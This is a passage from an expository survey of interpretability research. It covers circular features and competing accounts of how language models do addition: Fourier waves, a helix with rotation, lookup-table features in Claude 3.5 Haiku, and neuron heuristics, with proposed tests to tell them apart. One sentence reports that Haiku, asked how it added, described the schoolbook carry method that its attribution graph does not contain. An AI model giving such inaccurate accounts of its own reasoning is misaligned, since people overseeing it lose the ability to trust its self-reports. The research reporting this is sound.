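On a circle of radius r in that plane, the two terms are r²cos²θ and r²sin²θ, so z is r² at every angle. One unit therefore responds to the whole circle, whereas an SAE would need several atoms. In the paper's terms, a circle needs a unit of rank 2, and a sphere needs one of rank 3.

But the coefficient z is the same at every angle, so it shows only that a weekday is present, not which one. To find the day, one has to project the activation onto the unit's two directions. The unit is still useful because it identifies the plane, which SAEs don't do.

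A short calculation, not taken from the paper, shows what a complete code would need. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild all products of pairs of entries, not the activation itself. In the circle's plane, these products are

r²cos²θ = ½r²(1 + cos 2θ), r²sin²θ = ½r²(1 − cos 2θ) and r²cos θ sin θ = ½r² sin 2θ.

The round unit can supply only the constant part, which is half of the total squared size. Rebuilding the rest takes two more units, for cos 2θ and sin 2θ. Even then, opposite points get the same code because their doubled angles coincide, so January and July would be indistinguishable on a centred circle of months. The problem doesn't affect weekdays, because no two of the seven are opposite. An intensity direction alongside the circle, as in GPT-2, also prevents it, because the products of the intensity with the cosine and sine differ between opposite points.

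*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* tests three versions of a bilinear autoencoder on Alibaba's 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. In the first version, each unit has one dimension. In the second, each unit combines a few directions from a shared set, and the third removes that limit. Reconstruction error fell from the first version to the third in every layer tested. In the second version, five dimensions accounted for most of what a typical unit responds to, which suggests that many of the language model's concepts occupy a few dimensions.

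Retraining with a different sparsity penalty gave units that agreed only 15% to 50% with the earlier ones, while the overall spaces agreed more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Individual dictionary entries therefore remain unstable even with curved units. The paper suggests asking which decomposition is easiest to interpret instead of which one is true.

The paper gives little direct evidence on circles. It describes four common patterns, none of them circular: cones, clusters, gradual transitions between concepts, and units that respond with opposite signs to related concepts. One unit responds to specific years, but its plot shows several overlapping lines instead of the ring that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. The paper also leaves causal tests to future work, so it is unknown whether editing an activation within one of these units would change the model's answers as reliably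 as editing Mistral's weekday circle did.

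## Addition in language models: rotation or lookup table

The weekday experiments on Mistral left open whether the model rotates or looks up its answers in a table. For ordinary addition, some researchers conclude that language models place numbers on circles and add by rotating. Anthropic's researchers instead found features that each respond to one pair of last digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, like entries in a memorised addition table.

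### Numbers as sums of waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.7% of held-out sums correctly. They found periodic patterns inside it, even though ordinary sums don't wrap around, so circles are not an obvious way to compute them.

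"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" measures how much each layer's attention and MLP raise the score of every possible answer. For 15 + 93 = 108, most MLPs favour numbers close to 108. Some also favour numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of even numbers, which leave no remainder when divided by 2. A Fourier transform of the scores showed strong waves with short periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 repeats every 10 numbers, so numbers 10 apart have the same position on a circle of period 10.

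In this account, long waves give the approximate size of the answer and short waves settle its last digit. Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing either the long waves or the short ones (periods up to about 10) from the layers' outputs. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

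Removing low-frequency Fourier components from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing high-frequency components from attention led to errors smaller than 6.

The short waves came from the model's earlier training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the sums alone, starting from random weights, it developed no such waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, with many of its errors off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained the same way. But when they gave it the number embeddings from the pre-trained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

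### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any extra training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

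The list in brackets has nine entries, and the fitted matrix C assigns each one a direction in activation space. With a single period, the formula traces an ordinary helix, because the point circles while it moves along a line. With four periods, each number has a position on four circles and on one shared line. For whole numbers, the sine of period 2 is always zero, so that circle consists of only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, and a single direction is enough to represent it.

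To fit the helix, they reduced each layer's activations to 100 principal components and found C by linear regression. They then tested the fit by patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of the model with a value taken from another. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted point for the right one, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. For comparison, they also patched in the true activation, its first principal components, and a polynomial fit. These are the results for GPT-J on six tasks, at the best layer for each method:

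| Task | True activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the true activation and clearly beats PCA. It does worse than PCA on division and multiplication, and slightly worse on solving the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that number representations contain structure that the helix misses.

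Several checks supported the result for addition. The helix still beat PCA when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the other 20%. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no effect. Deleting the helix's dimensions damaged the model's addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

They propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm, the method of rotation known from small networks, in four steps:

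1. The tokens for the two numbers hold helix(a) and helix(b).
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, build helix(a + b).
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn helix(a + b) into scores for the possible answers.

At some layers, patching in helix(a + b), which has only nine terms, at the last token worked better than patching in 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined the 1% of GPT-J's neurons that mattered most. The inputs to these neurons followed waves in a and b before layer 19, and mainly waves in a + b from layer 19 onwards. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance.

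This method is a rotation only if its third step is correct, and that step has the least evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect the MLPs to use the angle-addition identities, but could not isolate the multiplication. The evidence for helix(a + b) is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that this model uses a modified method because it has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the activation. In their account, attention and the MLPs also divide the work differently than in GPT-2 XL, where attention handled most of the short waves.

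A model might represent numbers on circles rather than a line because a line requires great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their points on it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. On a circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so small errors do less harm.

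### A table of last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. For a single prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows which features raise the activity of which others on the way to the answer.

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair, written _6 + _9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the size estimate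 only needs to be within 5 of the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features for pairs "lookup table" features and write that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. When they asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, with a carried 1, but the graph contains no such procedure.

In a companion study, the same team reversed the sign of the features' activity. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the team warned against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers. Reversing the _6 + _9 feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, which resembles the small errors GPT-2 XL made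 after Zhou and colleagues removed its short waves.

The clearest intervention used a text with no explicit sum. The _6 + _9 feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's volumes are numbered from 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the _6 + _9 feature with the one for _9 + _9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the model uses what the feature represents. However, a model that adds by rotation would respond the same way, because changing a 6 to a 9 moves a point three steps around the period-10 circle, and the answer also moves by three.

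Transcoders have a reason to produce features for pairs, whatever method the model uses. Suppose that a feature applies a ReLU to u(a) + v(b) − c, where u and v are its readings of the two numbers and c is a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the values for those two sums must be positive. Added together, they are

u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) − 2c,

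which is also the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those must therefore be positive too, and the feature responds to a sum of 4 or 6. The companion study uses this argument to explain why a transcoder needs an intermediate step between the input numbers and a feature for their sum. A feature for one pair of digits can supply that step. The argument applies equally to ordinary neurons with one non-linear function, so the model may need intermediate steps as well, but they need not be the same ones.

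Lindsey and colleagues present their graphs as hypotheses about the model. They say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples are success cases.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied neurons instead of transcoder features, testing GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four arithmetic operations. They identified the attention heads and MLPs that matter for arithmetic. Replacing the output of all the others with its average preserved 96% of the model's performance. In the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for each operation.

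Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, the range includes the right answer, 158. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that also contain 158, and the small increases add up. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem, and these often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of answers directly.

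Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. They call the model's method a "bag of heuristics", neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. They consider the Fourier features described by Zhou and colleagues only one part of it.

Neurons that follow waves can also meet their criterion. A neuron matches a pattern if more than 60% of the prompts that activate it most strongly overlap with the prompts that fit the pattern. A neuron for "both numbers are odd" would pass, and it follows a wave of period 2 in each number. A neuron for a range of results could be responding to the peak of a long wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the most important neurons of GPT-J, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, so the two teams may be describing some of the same neurons differently. This is less clear for Llama 3, where Kantamneni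 and Tegmark note that some of the published neuron patterns look unlike those they found in GPT-J.

### Where the accounts conflict

The features in Haiku are roughly what a sparse dictionary should return for a helix. A number's last digit determines its position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. As in the network for p = 113, a sparsity penalty favours a single atom that covers all the positions together, so the dictionary would have one atom for each last digit. If the three circles have equal radii, two different last-digit atoms have a cosine similarity of at most 0.17, so an atom for "ends in 6" would look unrelated to one for "ends in 7". Positions on the line and the circle of period 100 change slowly from one number to the next, so a dictionary could cover them with features such as "near 36". None of these studies fitted a helix to Haiku, so whether it has one remains to be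 checked.

The pair features fit this picture too. An angle for the last digit of a and another for the last digit of b together specify a point on a torus, and _6 + _9 covers one of 100 patches on it. The ten patches whose digits add up to 5 or 15 form a diagonal band around the torus, and all ten would feed into "the sum ends in 5". In this case, the two accounts describe the same mechanism, and the table is only how the transcoder divides it up.

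But a helix before the addition and another after it do not require rotation in between. A short calculation, which doesn't come from any of these studies, shows how a table could connect them. Let d be the difference between two last digits, and define

s(d) = cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10).

This equals 3 if the digits are the same and at most 0.5 if they differ. The neuron

ReLU(s(a − 6) + s(b − 9) − 4)

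therefore outputs 2 if a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and zero for every other pair. Its input is a weighted sum of the cosines and sines in helix(a) and helix(b), so an ordinary MLP could compute it. A hundred neurons of this type, each writing the helix point for its own answer, would produce the last-digit part of helix(a + b) from a table. Patching the helices at either end would give the same results as it does for a model that rotates.

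The accounts therefore conflict only over the neurons that combine the two numbers. The model uses a lookup table if each pair of digits has its own neurons, and rotation if the same neurons handle all pairs and the answer depends on how their outputs add up.

Errors that are multiples of 10 don't show whether a model adds by rotation or with a lookup table. Both accounts predict them, because in both, the model computes the last digit separately from the answer's size. GPT-J's wrong answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Zhou and colleagues report that all the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on the sums they were given were multiples of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark ruled out the possibility that GPT-J was failing to carry, because its answers were no more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits added up to more than 10.

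These studies also used the two methods on different models. Anthropic's researchers applied transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helices to three open models. The models may add in different ways, in which case both accounts could be right.

### One mechanism for months, weekdays and numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons that combine two numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as "What month is six months after August?" For steps of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

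Feucht and colleagues found that this model works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Since the model represents months on a circle, it could find the answer more directly by rotating halfway round.

To find where the addition happens, the researchers searched each layer for a small subspace that holds a particular quantity, such as the starting month. If the subspace is right, replacing its contents with those from another prompt should change the answer as if the starting month had changed. Just before the MLP in layer 18, this worked more than 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could edit the answer instead. So the two inputs seem to combine in this MLP. But the researchers could not reliably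 find the answer represented on a circle of months, weekdays or hours until layers 22 to 25.

They then moved activations between tasks. When they patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly without patching. In the other direction, they patched the result for six months after August into an ordinary sum, and the model answered 14. If the model had added modulo 12, the patched result would have been 2. This test worked in more than 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, count as successes.

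When the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, patching still recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

These results change how to interpret the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found. In Llama 3.1 8B, one circle represents the starting day and another represents the answer, but the model does the addition on other circles. Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues did most of their interventions, may work differently.

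Llama uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for addition. Feucht and colleagues found them by training probes on ordinary sums. They then used the same probes to move the activations for months, weekdays and hours to the positions for other sums, and the model's answers changed to match. This worked only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal radius, which they take as a sign that later layers also rely on something else.

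Most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead reduced it only to 86%. Most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, so the researchers think they missed some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period, and each group writes to the plane of its own circle. For 18 + 4, the period-5 neurons output vectors in the plane of the period-5 circle, and the sum of these vectors points to the position of 22 on that circle. The other groups do the same in their own planes.

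The computation looks much more like rotation than a table of last digits. A table with one neuron per pair of last digits would need 100 neurons, or 55 if order doesn't matter, and there are only 28. But within a single period, some neurons resemble table entries. One period-5 neuron multiplies a signal for starting values divisible by 5 by a signal for steps that leave a remainder of 1, which roughly picks out one of the 25 pairs of remainders. On the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons separate the inputs this way, with one factor depending on the starting value and the other on the step. Gated MLPs can easily do this kind of multiplication, which the Clock algorithm also needs. The argument that a transcoder must use intermediate steps doesn't apply to a gated neuron, because a product can be positive when both factors are negative.

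Feucht and colleagues do not claim that other models have the same mechanism. But Haiku resembles Llama in at least one way, since both models use one addition mechanism for several tasks. In Haiku, the feature used for 36 + 59 also helps predict the year of a journal volume.

Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for testing whether a transcoder represents rotation as a lookup table. Researchers could train one on the layer 18 MLP and look at its features for sums. If it had features like _6 + _9, even though the neurons it replaces are grouped by period, the same could have happened in Haiku.

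### Tests that could separate rotation from a table

Three interventions should have different results under the two accounts:

| Test | Rotation | Table of last digits |
|---|---|---|
| Turn one number's point halfway to the next digit | The answer's point turns by the same angle and keeps its length | The point may stretch, shrink or vanish, depending on the width of the entries |
| Disable the neurons for one period | All sums become less certain in the same way | Neurons belong to pairs, so disabling some affects only those pairs |
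| Give the model a pair of last digits that it never saw in training | It adds correctly | It has no entry for the pair |

No study described here ran the first test on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark came closest by fitting a circle of period 100 without any numbers ending in 3 and then locating those numbers on it. For instance, 93 landed between 89 and 95. This supports a continuous representation of numbers but doesn't test how the model adds them. A full test would measure the answer's distance from the circle's center as well as its direction, because a lookup table with wide entries can get the direction right.

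For the second test, we can use s(d) to predict the effect of removing period 2. With equal weights on periods 2, 5 and 10, the right last digit scores 3 and the best wrong one scores 0.5. Without period 2, the right digit scores 2 and its two neighbours score 1.12, so the model should be off by 1 more often. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the only two period-2 neurons they had found, probability did shift from the right answer to its neighbours.

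This is evidence that Llama computes by period, but period 2 is the least informative case because a table of odd and even combinations needs only four entries. One of the two neurons responds to an even number plus an odd one, and the other only to two even numbers, much as table entries would. Longer periods would give a stronger test. Removing period 5 should cause errors of 2, and removing period 10 should cause errors of 4 or 6. There would be no reason to expect those particular errors if Llama used a table of last digits.

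Zhou and colleagues' held-out sums resemble the third test, but they rule out only a table with an entry for every pair of numbers. Between 0 and 260, 26 numbers end in 6 and 26 end in 9, which makes 676 sums of the form _6 + _9. With 80% of the data used for training, the model would have seen about 540 of them. A table of last digits would also cover the rest.

Ordinary training text will include sums with every pair of last digits, so the test needs a model whose training data researchers can control. One suitable model would be the small GPT-2 that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights, with only its number embeddings taken from the pre-trained model. Researchers could repeat that training without any sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in either order. If the model still answered 36 + 59 correctly, it could not be using a memorised entry for 6 + 9.
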